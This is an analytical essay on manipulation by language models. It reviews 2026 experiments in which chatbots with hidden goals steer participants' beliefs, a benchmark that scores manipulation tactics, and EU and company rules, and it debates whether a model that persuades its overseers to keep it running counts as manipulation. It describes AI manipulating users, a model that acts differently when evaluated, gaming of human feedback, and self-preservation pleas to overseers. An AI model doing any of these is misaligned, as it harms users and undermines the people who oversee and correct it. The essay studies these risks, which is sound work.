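In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Their definition comes from philosophy and draws on Noggle, Klenk, and Susser and colleagues, who disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, whereas Cohen thinks the two only overlap.

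They distinguish two ways manipulation can do harm. Process harm is the wrong that the attempt itself does to someone's reasoning, so on their view all manipulation involves it. Outcome harm is the bad result if the attempt succeeds, such as a purchase the target would have been better off without. A failed attempt may leave its target no worse off, so process harm is closer to what most people would call a wrong than a harm.

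Experiments estimate process harm by a model's propensity, or how often it uses manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by its efficacy, or how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result.

The researchers ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, with 10,101 participants in total. In the American finance experiment, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly tried to move them towards one of the funds, and divided the money again. Finally, they were given what they believed was a chance to stake a real one-dollar bonus on their choice.

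About a third of the participants talked to a model under "explicit steering", which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model under "non-explicit steering". It had the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention these tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest, a control group, read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

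The table shows how many people switched sides, among those who had begun on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Subject | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people switched under explicit steering and 175 did not, which gives odds of about 1.9. The odds with the cards were about 0.5, so explicit steering multiplied them by 3.4. The odds ratio was 2.1 in public policy and 1.4 in health.

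Effects on behaviour were smaller. In finance, 62% of people staked some of their bonus after explicit steering and 60% after non-explicit steering, compared with 52% after reading the cards. For public policy, the corresponding shares who agreed to sign a petition were 40%, 39% and 34%. Neither model clearly changed what people did about health.

The weak results for health may be due more to the experiment than to people's good sense about medicine. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on this subject, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its script. The AI was also compared with unusually persuasive health cards, which presented their arguments as reviews by people who had tried the supplements.

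Results also varied between countries. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Those in India were more likely to commit to some action on health and public policy, although their existing beliefs on these subjects strengthened less often. A company that tested its model only on Americans, or measured only beliefs, would have missed this pattern.

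### Why more tactics did not bring more success

To measure propensity, another AI model searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, or "cues":

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- making someone doubt the people and institutions around them
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

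At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. In the second case, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues, and the goal was enough to produce some manipulative behaviour.

But using tactics more than three times as often made little difference to how many people switched sides on public policy, and the gap between 49% and 46% could easily be due to chance. Explicit steering worked better on some measures in finance and health, so Akbulut and colleagues conclude only that propensity does not *consistently* predict efficacy.

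People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or made them doubt their surroundings. Appeals to fear and guilt may have put people off, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting. The correlations do not show which explanation is correct.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. In the study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, in most cases without knowing that it had a hidden incentive. The researchers applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that predicted the movement directly did moderately well, with correlations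 of about 0.3 to 0.5, so the conversations contained clues that were not reflected in the scores.

The most likely explanation is that a manipulative chatbot also gives ordinary arguments. Both DeepMind models made a one-sided case for a policy, and if people were persuaded mostly by those arguments, a guilt trip would add little. Counting tactics also doesn't measure how well each one suited the person it was aimed at.

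Errors in the count weaken correlations between tactics and success, so they may hide part of the relationship. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a harder set, where the standard was the opinion of ordinary human raters. These errors can't explain why explicit steering did so little better on public policy, because that comparison doesn't depend on the judge.

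The list of cues also fits the definition imperfectly. The surgeon who says "90% survive" rather than "10% die" exploits a bias, which seems to meet the definition, but this kind of framing is not on the list. The guilt cue, on the other hand, is too broad. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, but an appeal to guilt counts if it makes someone feel they have done wrong, even when they have. The cue would therefore include the father who makes his daughter feel guilty about embezzling, which is Barnhill's example of influence that is not manipulative.

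### Why "persuasive" and not "manipulative" efficacy?

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments, manipulative tactics or both. The control group read cards, so the comparison shows how much more effect a persuasive conversation with an AI has than reading. Some of that difference would remain even if the AI were scrupulously honest. To isolate the effect of manipulation, the researchers would have needed another chatbot that argued for the same conclusions openly and fairly.

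The measure also leaves out whether the outcome was harmful. The researchers assigned the direction of persuasion at random, so some participants moved towards the steady fund and others towards the risky one. Moving towards the steady fund might be good for someone who cannot afford to lose money. For ethical reasons the researchers could not cause serious losses, and they treat belief change as a proxy for harm. But belief change measures the power to change minds, which could be used to help or harm people.

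*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison, though it studies falsehood rather than manipulation. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. When the models were free to lie, they could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them, which suggests that much of its persuasiveness had come from false claims. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

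A developer who relied on this test would have good reason to insist on accuracy. But an accurate chatbot can still leave out the evidence that would change someone's mind, as in Breakey's rational manipulation. Conspiracy theories may make accuracy look like a better safeguard than it is, because there are usually few true facts that can be used to promote them, while a salesman or an AI pleading to stay switched on may have many true facts to use.

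### Scoring tactics without people

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many developers would prefer a test that needs no human participants. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) built one from 1,000 invented situations, such as someone about to retire deciding how to invest a pension. They define manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with rational deliberation in order to move someone towards the manipulator's goals.

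In each situation, the model under test advised a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, for four turns. A version of GPT-4o then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including fabrication, false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence. These scores were added to give a total out of 150. The scoring model also read the tested model's written reasoning, which the simulated user could not see.

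Yue and colleagues tested 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly more than the other nine. These four were among the most capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 was about as capable and scored lower, so greater ability does not inevitably make a model more manipulative.

The benchmark is useful for comparing models under identical conditions and for testing whether changing a model's instructions improves its behavior. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence each fell by more than a point.

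Testing with simulated users is much less useful for estimating how many people a model would influence. Yue and colleagues included an index of how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement, which had a correlation of about −0.89 with the total manipulation score. The correlation is weaker evidence that the tactics work than its size suggests, and the experiments with people point the other way. It is between averages for each model and type of situation, which smooth out differences between individual conversations, and a language model playing a vulnerable user may simply give way when the script seems to call for it. In the DeepMind study, simulated participants also drew out more manipulation than real ones did. Under explicit steering, cues appeared in 64.5% of responses to simulated participants, about twice the rate with people.

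"Strategic sandbagging", which roughly means feigning weakness to lower the user's guard, was among the most common strategies, but its scores may not always reflect harmful manipulation. Simulated users kept more independence where its scores were higher, and it became more common in DeepSeek-V3.2 after the instruction to respect autonomy. Yue and colleagues suggest that some of it may be cautious wording instead. If so, a model that openly admits the limits of its knowledge could receive a worse total score for doing so.

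### What happens when users can see the influence?

If manipulation depends on being hidden, exposing it should weaken it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests this with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as getting someone who asked about managing money to make high-risk decisions. It could choose from 17 manipulative tactics. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but 238 people used an interface that exposed what it was doing.

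After the chatbot's third reply, this interface warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled any reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a labelled reply to see the relevant phrase, how it might influence them and what intention might be behind it.

People without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point belief scale. People with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less, and some of that shift may have happened during the chatbot's first three replies, before they had seen any warning. People with the interface also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, but they accused it of bias or manipulation, or told it to stop manipulating them, in fewer than one message in twenty.

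This is good evidence that disclosure can protect people, but it doesn't show which part of the disclosure protected them. The warning alone might have been enough, since a person who learns that an adviser may be manipulative has reason to ignore all its advice, good or bad. The researchers could have tested this by putting the same general warning on an honest chatbot. If people had ignored its advice too, the interface would have been making them distrustful more than helping them recognise tactics.

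The content of a disclosure matters. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label. The label disclosed the message's author but no tactic or hidden aim, and knowing who wrote an argument may give readers little reason to reject it.

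A real version of the interface would also be harder to build. The researchers took the labels from the plan the chatbot wrote before each reply. When they tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) seem to have found the opposite: hidden influence did very little, and open persuasion did a lot. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.

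The instructions let the chatbot add one or two sentences for or against the policy, once per conversation, and only if the conversation was already about something like jobs, taxes or automation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end about 500 of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers then treated support for payments of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved this vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the hidden argument had a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

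The two experiments varied different things, so their results do not conflict. In the DISARM experiment, all participants talked to the same manipulative chatbot, but only some could see what it was doing. Velez and colleagues compared two ways of arguing that differed in more than openness.

The most obvious of the others is how much persuasion people were exposed to. The hidden chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did raise the subject, the sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A DISARM user, by contrast, sent at least seven messages about a single topic to a chatbot that was trying to influence her throughout.

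The hidden argument's rarity only partly explains its small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved the people it reached by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded, so a passing remark in a conversation about something else may have little effect however often it is repeated.

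Timing probably mattered too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but a participant might have seen the last hidden argument weeks before the final survey. They had planned a later survey to check whether the 21-point effect lasted, but cancelled it because the hidden argument had so little effect.

An earlier trial on the same platform gives the best evidence that hiding an influence does not by itself make it weak. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media was good for mental health, while the other half received a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden argument about basic income. The persuasion was equally hidden in both trials, but in this one people discussed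 the subject at length. The effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later and was no longer detectable by the final survey.

The topics and tactics also differed. The DISARM chatbot gave personal advice and used tactics such as flattery and false scarcity to pursue an aim that would harm the user. A user who learns this has a strong reason to discount what the chatbot says. The hidden chatbot in the other experiment was told only to argue briefly for or against a public policy. Someone who learns that a speaker favours basic income has much less reason to discount the argument, which may be why open persuasion could still work so well.

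Together, the results suggest that secrecy helps an influencer whose aim would put people off, but limits how much they can influence people. To stay hidden, the chatbot had to be brief and wait for an opening. Even then, its users were slightly more likely than others to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. If a company instructed its chatbot to argue harder, it would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

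These experiments don't settle whether manipulation must be hidden by definition. The hidden chatbot fits the view that manipulation is hidden influence fairly well, at least if slipping an opinion into apparently neutral help exploits a weakness in its users. But it would have a propensity score of zero if its arguments were sound and it used none of DeepMind's eight cues.

### Campaigns and overseers

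Each participant in these experiments dealt with an AI or a message alone, so the experiments do not capture the distinctive effects of a coordinated campaign. In Amplified truth, readers are misled because hundreds of accounts seem to agree with one another, and those readers may then influence their friends. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study only partly addresses the manipulation of groups and does not cover people using AI to write material for influence campaigns.

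In the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, which involved thousands of voters, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view. It pushed supporters of basic income one way and opponents the other, so even a large effect on individuals could have left overall public support much the same. A real campaign would instead push everyone in the same direction, so a shift of one point could decide a close election. A campaign might also work by giving people false impressions of what others think, an effect that a study of private chatbot conversations does not measure.

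The experiments also provide little evidence about how well an AI could manipulate its overseers. No participant had authority over the AI, and the researchers had chosen any goal it pursued. An overseer may know much more about AI than the average participant and have records of the system's past actions, so she could be harder to fool. But she may also work with the same system for months and depend on it to explain its own behaviour. Researchers could study this by asking people to decide whether an AI should keep running, giving the AI a reason to prefer one answer, and comparing these people's decisions with those of people who saw the same evidence without hearing from the AI.

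## What rules and company policies prohibit

Legislators, unlike researchers, have to settle on one definition of manipulation, because companies need to know in advance what they may not do. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. Companies that break the ban, whether they developed the system or only use it, can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

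### Article 5, condition by condition

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025, break it into four conditions. A practice falls under the ban only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
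3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must make people appreciably less able to decide on an informed basis, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to those people or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The technique must also plausibly cause the harm by distorting behaviour. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the bans by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this causal link as a fifth condition.

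The first condition excludes the Guilt trip because it involves no AI. Even if your friend had a chatbot write his sulking messages, the Act would impose no duties on him, because his use would be purely personal. The chatbot's provider would still have to obey the ban.

The second condition joins three kinds of technique with "or", much as some philosophers join trickery and pressure. The Act defines none of them, so the Commission had to define them. It describes subliminal techniques as ones that leave a person unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effects. Its examples include images that flash past too quickly to notice and misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. This reading is broad enough that much ordinary recommendation might count as subliminal if the other conditions did not exclude it, because few users know how a modern recommender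 works.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. Even accurate information may count. The Commission takes EU consumer law as a guide, and the Court of Justice has held under that law that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. An adviser who mentioned only the facts that suited him could therefore be using a deceptive technique.

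Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. Unlike the hidden-influence view, European law doesn't require them to be hidden. The Act's preamble includes influence that people notice but cannot control or resist, so an AI companion that openly acted hurt whenever a lonely user tried to log off could count as manipulative. The Commission also says that manipulative techniques undermine "individual autonomy and free choices", but philosophers disagree about when influence does that.

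### Does "purposefully" require a purpose?

The European Commission reads the ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques as covering systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", although the phrase suggests that somebody has to intend the manipulation. On its reading, a technique qualifies if it is designed to undermine free choice or "objectively" aims to. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues for the point that a model might learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them. A model might also learn them as a way of gaming human feedback, which is roughly what happened with the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings.

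Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. Similarly, the Commission doesn't normally regard a chatbot making up facts as a deceptive technique if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

This makes the test resemble the negligence standard that Graff proposed for social media companies. Oddly, it also means that two chatbots could treat their users identically and only the one from the careless company would be "purposefully manipulative". It would be clearer to say that both chatbots manipulate people, and that the careful company has a defence.

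The history of the Act gives the Commission's reading some support. The original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, and the final text added those that merely have this effect. But "purposefully" describes the technique, not its effect, and applies only to manipulative techniques, not to subliminal or deceptive ones. A company could therefore argue that the word must add a requirement, and that unintended effects matter only for subliminal and deceptive techniques. It could add that the Commission itself wants the bans interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

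The best reply is that the system itself may have the purpose. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for objectives that nobody explicitly programmed, and the Commission says that such an objective can be manipulative. A court could look for a manipulative objective by asking whether the system would have learned to behave differently if its behaviour had not influenced people. This is close to the behavioural test of intention that alignment researchers use.

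Courts do not have to accept this, because the guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) makes clear. The Court of Justice has the final word. When the Future of Privacy Forum began its commentary, no enforcement actions that might have tested the question had yet emerged under the Act.

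### How much distortion, and how much harm?

Authorities need to prove only that a system is capable of changing people's behaviour, not that it has already done so. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot meant to keep its users healthy that exploits the weaknesses of some of them and encourages them to exercise without resting or drinking water. If the provider has not taken proper precautions, the ban applies even if no user has had a heart attack.

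The authorities would normally ask how a technique affects the average member of the group it targets. They could therefore miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which gave harmful advice only to a few vulnerable users. When a system tailors its influence, the Commission allows the authorities to consider its effect on particular individuals instead.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends partly on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A serious injury would qualify, but a few bruises would not. The Act requires what Akbulut and colleagues call outcome harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, so process harm alone is not enough.

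This condition excludes much of what philosophers call manipulation. An AI that took the surgeon's place in Surgeon's frame would not be banned, because it would be steering the patient to the best operation. Drifting feed would usually be allowed too, because a narrower taste in videos is not a significant harm. The ban might apply if the feed made some users addicted or depressed.

Suppose the foreign state in Amplified truth used AI to run its fake accounts. The accounts deceive readers, but it is hard to say what significant harm each reader suffers from a false idea of what other citizens think. The Commission accepts that harm to society may compound harm to individuals, but its main categories of harm concern health, property and money. The Future of Privacy Forum says political profiling could have a significant effect on citizens without doing them significant harm. A campaign might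 therefore distort an election without meeting the fourth condition.

The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and European data protection authorities consider some manipulative designs unfair.

The ban can also apply when a system deceives its overseers. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, stops misbehaving, and starts again afterwards. The Commission calls this deceptive and particularly dangerous, because it defeats human oversight, and says it may be illegal if significant harm is reasonably likely. The system may harm people other than the evaluators it deceives.

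The AI in Honest plea deceives nobody. It openly makes sound arguments, which seem to count as the "lawful persuasion" that the Commission excludes from the ban. The Act also exempts research and testing before a new model's release, which is when overseers usually deal with it.

### Two separate risks in the Code of Practice

The Act places further duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with severe risks. Companies that sign it promise to look for certain risks throughout a model's development and use, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not. The chapter does not ban any behaviour by a model.

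Every signatory has to consider four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

The drafters define harmful manipulation as risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets are "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and the methods are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The drafters were especially concerned about long conversations and about influence that people cannot reasonably detect, but the definition doesn't require either.

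If the state in Amplified truth uses an advanced model to run its accounts, this definition covers the case much better than Article 5 does. It includes changes to beliefs as well as behaviour, it mentions damage to democratic processes, and, unlike the EU's concept of FIMI, it does not require the state to be foreign. But it would not cover a chatbot that talked one pensioner out of her savings, which Article 5 could.

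The drafters define loss of control as the danger of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment, deception, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes.

An AI that steers its overseers could fall under either heading, but loss of control fits better because it concerns the model's own behaviour and its effect on the people in charge. The manipulation heading could apply because someone who decides whether to shut down an advanced model is plausibly a high-stakes decision-maker. But the drafters write of "enabling" manipulation, the same verb they use for cyberattacks and weapons, which suggests they had in mind a person who uses the model to manipulate others.

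The fit is imperfect because an overseer whom an AI has talked out of pressing the off switch can still press it. The word "reliably" helps, since a switch is not a reliable safeguard if the AI can usually persuade people to leave it alone. Anyone worried about corrigibility would naturally read it this way, but a company that wanted to avoid the question could insist on the literal reading.

The European Commission's text gives some guidance for such doubts by requiring signatories to interpret the list of risks in good faith, in light of how probable and severe the harm is. A separate list of possible sources of risk includes "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", without tying them to either heading. A company could therefore test how well a model persuades people and use the result when it assesses loss of control.

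### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI track

AI companies also set their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind recently added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes this as a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm.

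King defines harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses "to trick people into making harmful choices", which makes a bad outcome part of the definition. Akbulut and colleagues, whose experiments King is introducing, hold that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. An AI that used the surgeon's wording to steer a patient to the best operation might be manipulating the patient by their definition, but it would not be harmful manipulation by King's.

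In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, each graded from "low" to "critical". The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer includes persuasion among its three tracked categories. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

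This explains who will handle the risk, but not why it no longer needs a threshold. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, the label for risks that the company still studies but does not formally track. OpenAI did give that label to deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards.

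The decision appears to stand. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but because of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version on 1 September, and the company's *Safety* news page listed no replacement among its posts up to 9 November.

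OpenAI has meanwhile brought manipulation back in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to show how it complies with the EU Code and a Californian law. The framework includes harmful manipulation as a category. Its definition begins like the Code's but leaves out beliefs and high-stakes decision-makers. The examples it gives are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

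This framework divides each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control into three tiers of increasing danger, but has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

Relying on monitoring after release is reasonable for influence operations, because no test of the model will reveal whether three hundred accounts belong to one office. The argument is weaker for private conversations, since Akbulut and colleagues have shown that researchers can measure persuasion with volunteers. It is weakest for overseers, because a model could influence the people who decide whether to release it, and they make that decision before monitoring begins.

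### What falls between the categories

The second International AI Safety Report defines manipulation more broadly than any of these. Under its definition, the target must lack full awareness or understanding, and the manipulator can be a person or an AI. This breadth suits a survey of the evidence but would be unworkable in a law with heavy fines, because the definition seems to include luring a friend to her own surprise party. It also excludes guilt trips that the target fully understands.

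| Text | Who manipulates | Who the victim is | Must harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | An AI system, whether or not anyone intended it | Any person or group | Yes, or be reasonably likely; it must be significant |
| Code of Practice, harmful manipulation | Apparently a person using a model | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | No, a serious risk is enough |
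| Code of Practice, loss of control | The model, if manipulation is the cause | The people who direct it, and anyone harmed as a result | No, a serious risk is enough |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | A person misusing a model | People in conversation with the model | No, but severe harm must be possible |
| OpenAI's 2026 framework, harmful manipulation | Mainly people running coordinated campaigns | The public | No, but there must be a risk of severe harm |
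| International AI Safety Report | A person or an AI | Anyone not fully aware of the influence | No |

The two companies' categories have different gaps. Google DeepMind's covers direct conversation, so it leaves out posts that an AI writes for fake accounts. OpenAI's examples are all campaigns, so a chatbot that manipulates its users one at a time, with no political aim, is at best a borderline case.

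Drifting feed usually falls outside both European texts. The harm is usually too slight for Article 5, and the Code applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models, which an ordinary recommender is not. If the system narrowed the tastes of a hundred million people, the total effect might be large even though the harm to each person would be small.

All of these rules also apply only when AI is involved. If the officials in Amplified truth wrote their posts by hand, readers would form the same false belief, but the broad definition in the International AI Safety Report would be the only text in the table that described what happened to them.

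Influence on overseers is the most serious gap. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control rank models by how much they can do without help and how well they evade detection, but a model that openly persuaded its overseers would not need to evade detection. Threatening them might count as extortion, which the framework includes under loss of control, while a model that gave them true but one-sided arguments might not reach a higher tier.

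The Model Spec's ban on hiding relevant information from overseers comes closest to covering such a plea, but misaligned models are the least likely to comply with it.

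## One hazard or three

Philosophers, security analysts and alignment researchers might be describing different aspects of the same problem, or using the word "manipulation" for several problems. Anyone trying to prevent manipulation needs to know which is true, because a remedy for one problem may not work against another.

### Five cases under five definitions

The table below applies five definitions to the five test cases. "Steering of overseers" means influencing their decisions about an AI because this serves the AI's goal. "Disputed" means that people who accept the definition could reasonably disagree about the verdict.

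| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery or pressure | FIMI | Training incentive | Steering of overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt trip | Disputed: your friend sulks openly, but some writers suspect that most such people try to hide their strategy | Yes, by pressure, though Noggle would add that you must have given in through weakness of will | No | No | No |
| Amplified truth | Yes | Yes, by trickery | Yes, if the story could affect politics | No, unless an AI trained on readers' reactions writes the posts | No |
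| Drifting feed | Disputed: users don't notice the change, but nobody intends it | Disputed: nobody sets out to trick the users, and a narrower taste may not be a fault | No | Yes, if training rewards later clicks | No |
| Honest plea | No, if the AI admits why it wants to stay on | No, if the overseer ends up with accurate beliefs | No | Disputed: staying on serves the AI's goal, but may never have raised its reward in training | Disputed: the arguments are sound, but the AI gives them to keep itself running |
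| Surgeon's frame | Yes | Disputed: the wording may correct an excessive fear or make the patient overconfident | No | No | No |

No case counts as manipulation under all five definitions. Amplified truth comes closest, with three. Honest plea does not clearly count under any of them, even though one of the main purposes of corrigibility is to prevent an AI from talking its overseer out of shutting it down.

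The five cases exaggerate the disagreement because they separate features that usually occur together. Suppose an AI trained on its overseer's approval secretly lied to her about its faults so that she would keep it running. This would count as manipulation under every definition in the table except the one for FIMI.

### The argument for three hazards

The disagreement suggests an argument that the word covers three hazards, one for each field:

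1. Philosophers, security analysts and alignment researchers define manipulation in ways that pick out different cases.
2. Hazards are distinct if they have different victims, causes and remedies.
3. The hazards that concern the three fields differ in all these ways.
4. So there are three hazards.

The table of cases supports the first premise, but people can disagree about examples because they define the same thing differently. Two doctors who diagnose a disease by different symptoms will treat some different patients, even though there may be only one disease. The argument therefore depends on whether the victims, causes and remedies differ, and whether those differences are enough to count as three hazards rather than one.

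| Definition | What is typically hidden | Whom it harms | Which remedy fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | The mechanism, and often the intention | The person influenced | Explaining how the influence works, or presenting the choice more fairly |
| Trickery or pressure | With trickery, usually the intention; with pressure, perhaps nothing | The person influenced | Correcting the mistake after a trick; making it easier to refuse under pressure |
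| FIMI | Often the sponsor, and the coordination between accounts | The public and its political processes | Exposing the operation and removing its accounts |
| Training incentive | The objective, or the ways in which the system can achieve it | The system's users | Changing what training rewards |
| Steering of overseers | The objective, or the facts that the AI leaves out | The overseer, and everyone who relies on her to stop the AI | Giving her evidence that does not come from the AI, and removing its reason to influence her |

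The remedies differ most clearly. In the DISARM experiment, an interface that exposed a chatbot's tactics protected many users, but exposure would not help you in Guilt trip, because you already know what your friend is doing. Removing fake accounts does nothing for people whose tastes a recommender has narrowed. Changing the recommender's reward would fix that, but it would not stop a foreign ministry whose officials write their own posts.

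The victims seem less distinct, because a public consists of people and an overseer is a person. But some of the harm in Amplified truth falls on people whom nobody has misled. A voter who never saw the fake posts still has to live under the government the posts helped to elect. Similarly, an overseer may lose nothing when she leaves a faulty AI running, while its users lose a great deal. This counts against a reply that someone who thinks there is only one hazard could make, that the same harm happens to one person in Surgeon's frame and to thousands in Amplified truth.

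The causes overlap more than the argument implies. A foreign state that uses an AI to manipulate people is normally misusing it, and an AI that steers its overseers is normally misaligned. But the cause can belong to one field and the method to another. For example, a state could hire a company whose recommender system has learned to make people angry, or a misaligned AI could run fake accounts.

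The second premise has a more basic problem. Water puts out burning paper but makes burning oil worse, and the two fires may have started in different ways. We still call both fires, and the same smoke alarm detects either. It is useful to count them as one hazard when choosing an alarm, but as two when choosing an extinguisher.

The argument is therefore a good reason to plan separately for deceived patients, deceived publics and steered overseers, but the three may still have something important in common. If they do, we might be able to look for it in all of them, as a smoke alarm detects different kinds of fire by their smoke.

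### A possible common core

The common element could be a failure to track or respond to reasons. Gorin and Renzo build their definitions on this idea, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle thinks he could state his mistake account in the same terms.

These accounts are about individuals. To cover all three fields, we would have to extend them to any process that ought to respond to reasons, such as a patient's decision about an operation, the way a public finds out what its members think, or an overseer's decision about whether to keep an AI running. Manipulation would then damage the process by making its result depend on something other than the relevant reasons.

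We can test for damage by asking whether the result would have changed if the reasons had been different. In Guilt trip, you would have given in to the sulking whether or not the favour was worth doing. An overseer who hears only reassuring things from an AI will keep it running whether or not it has a serious fault.

#### Amplified truth

Amplified truth is a difficult case for the proposal because the story is true and the readers may be reasoning well. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that many citizens care about the story and that few do. She thinks the chance of seeing hundreds of posts about it is 0.9 if many care and 0.1 if few do. When she sees the posts, she should conclude that there is a 90% chance that many people care:

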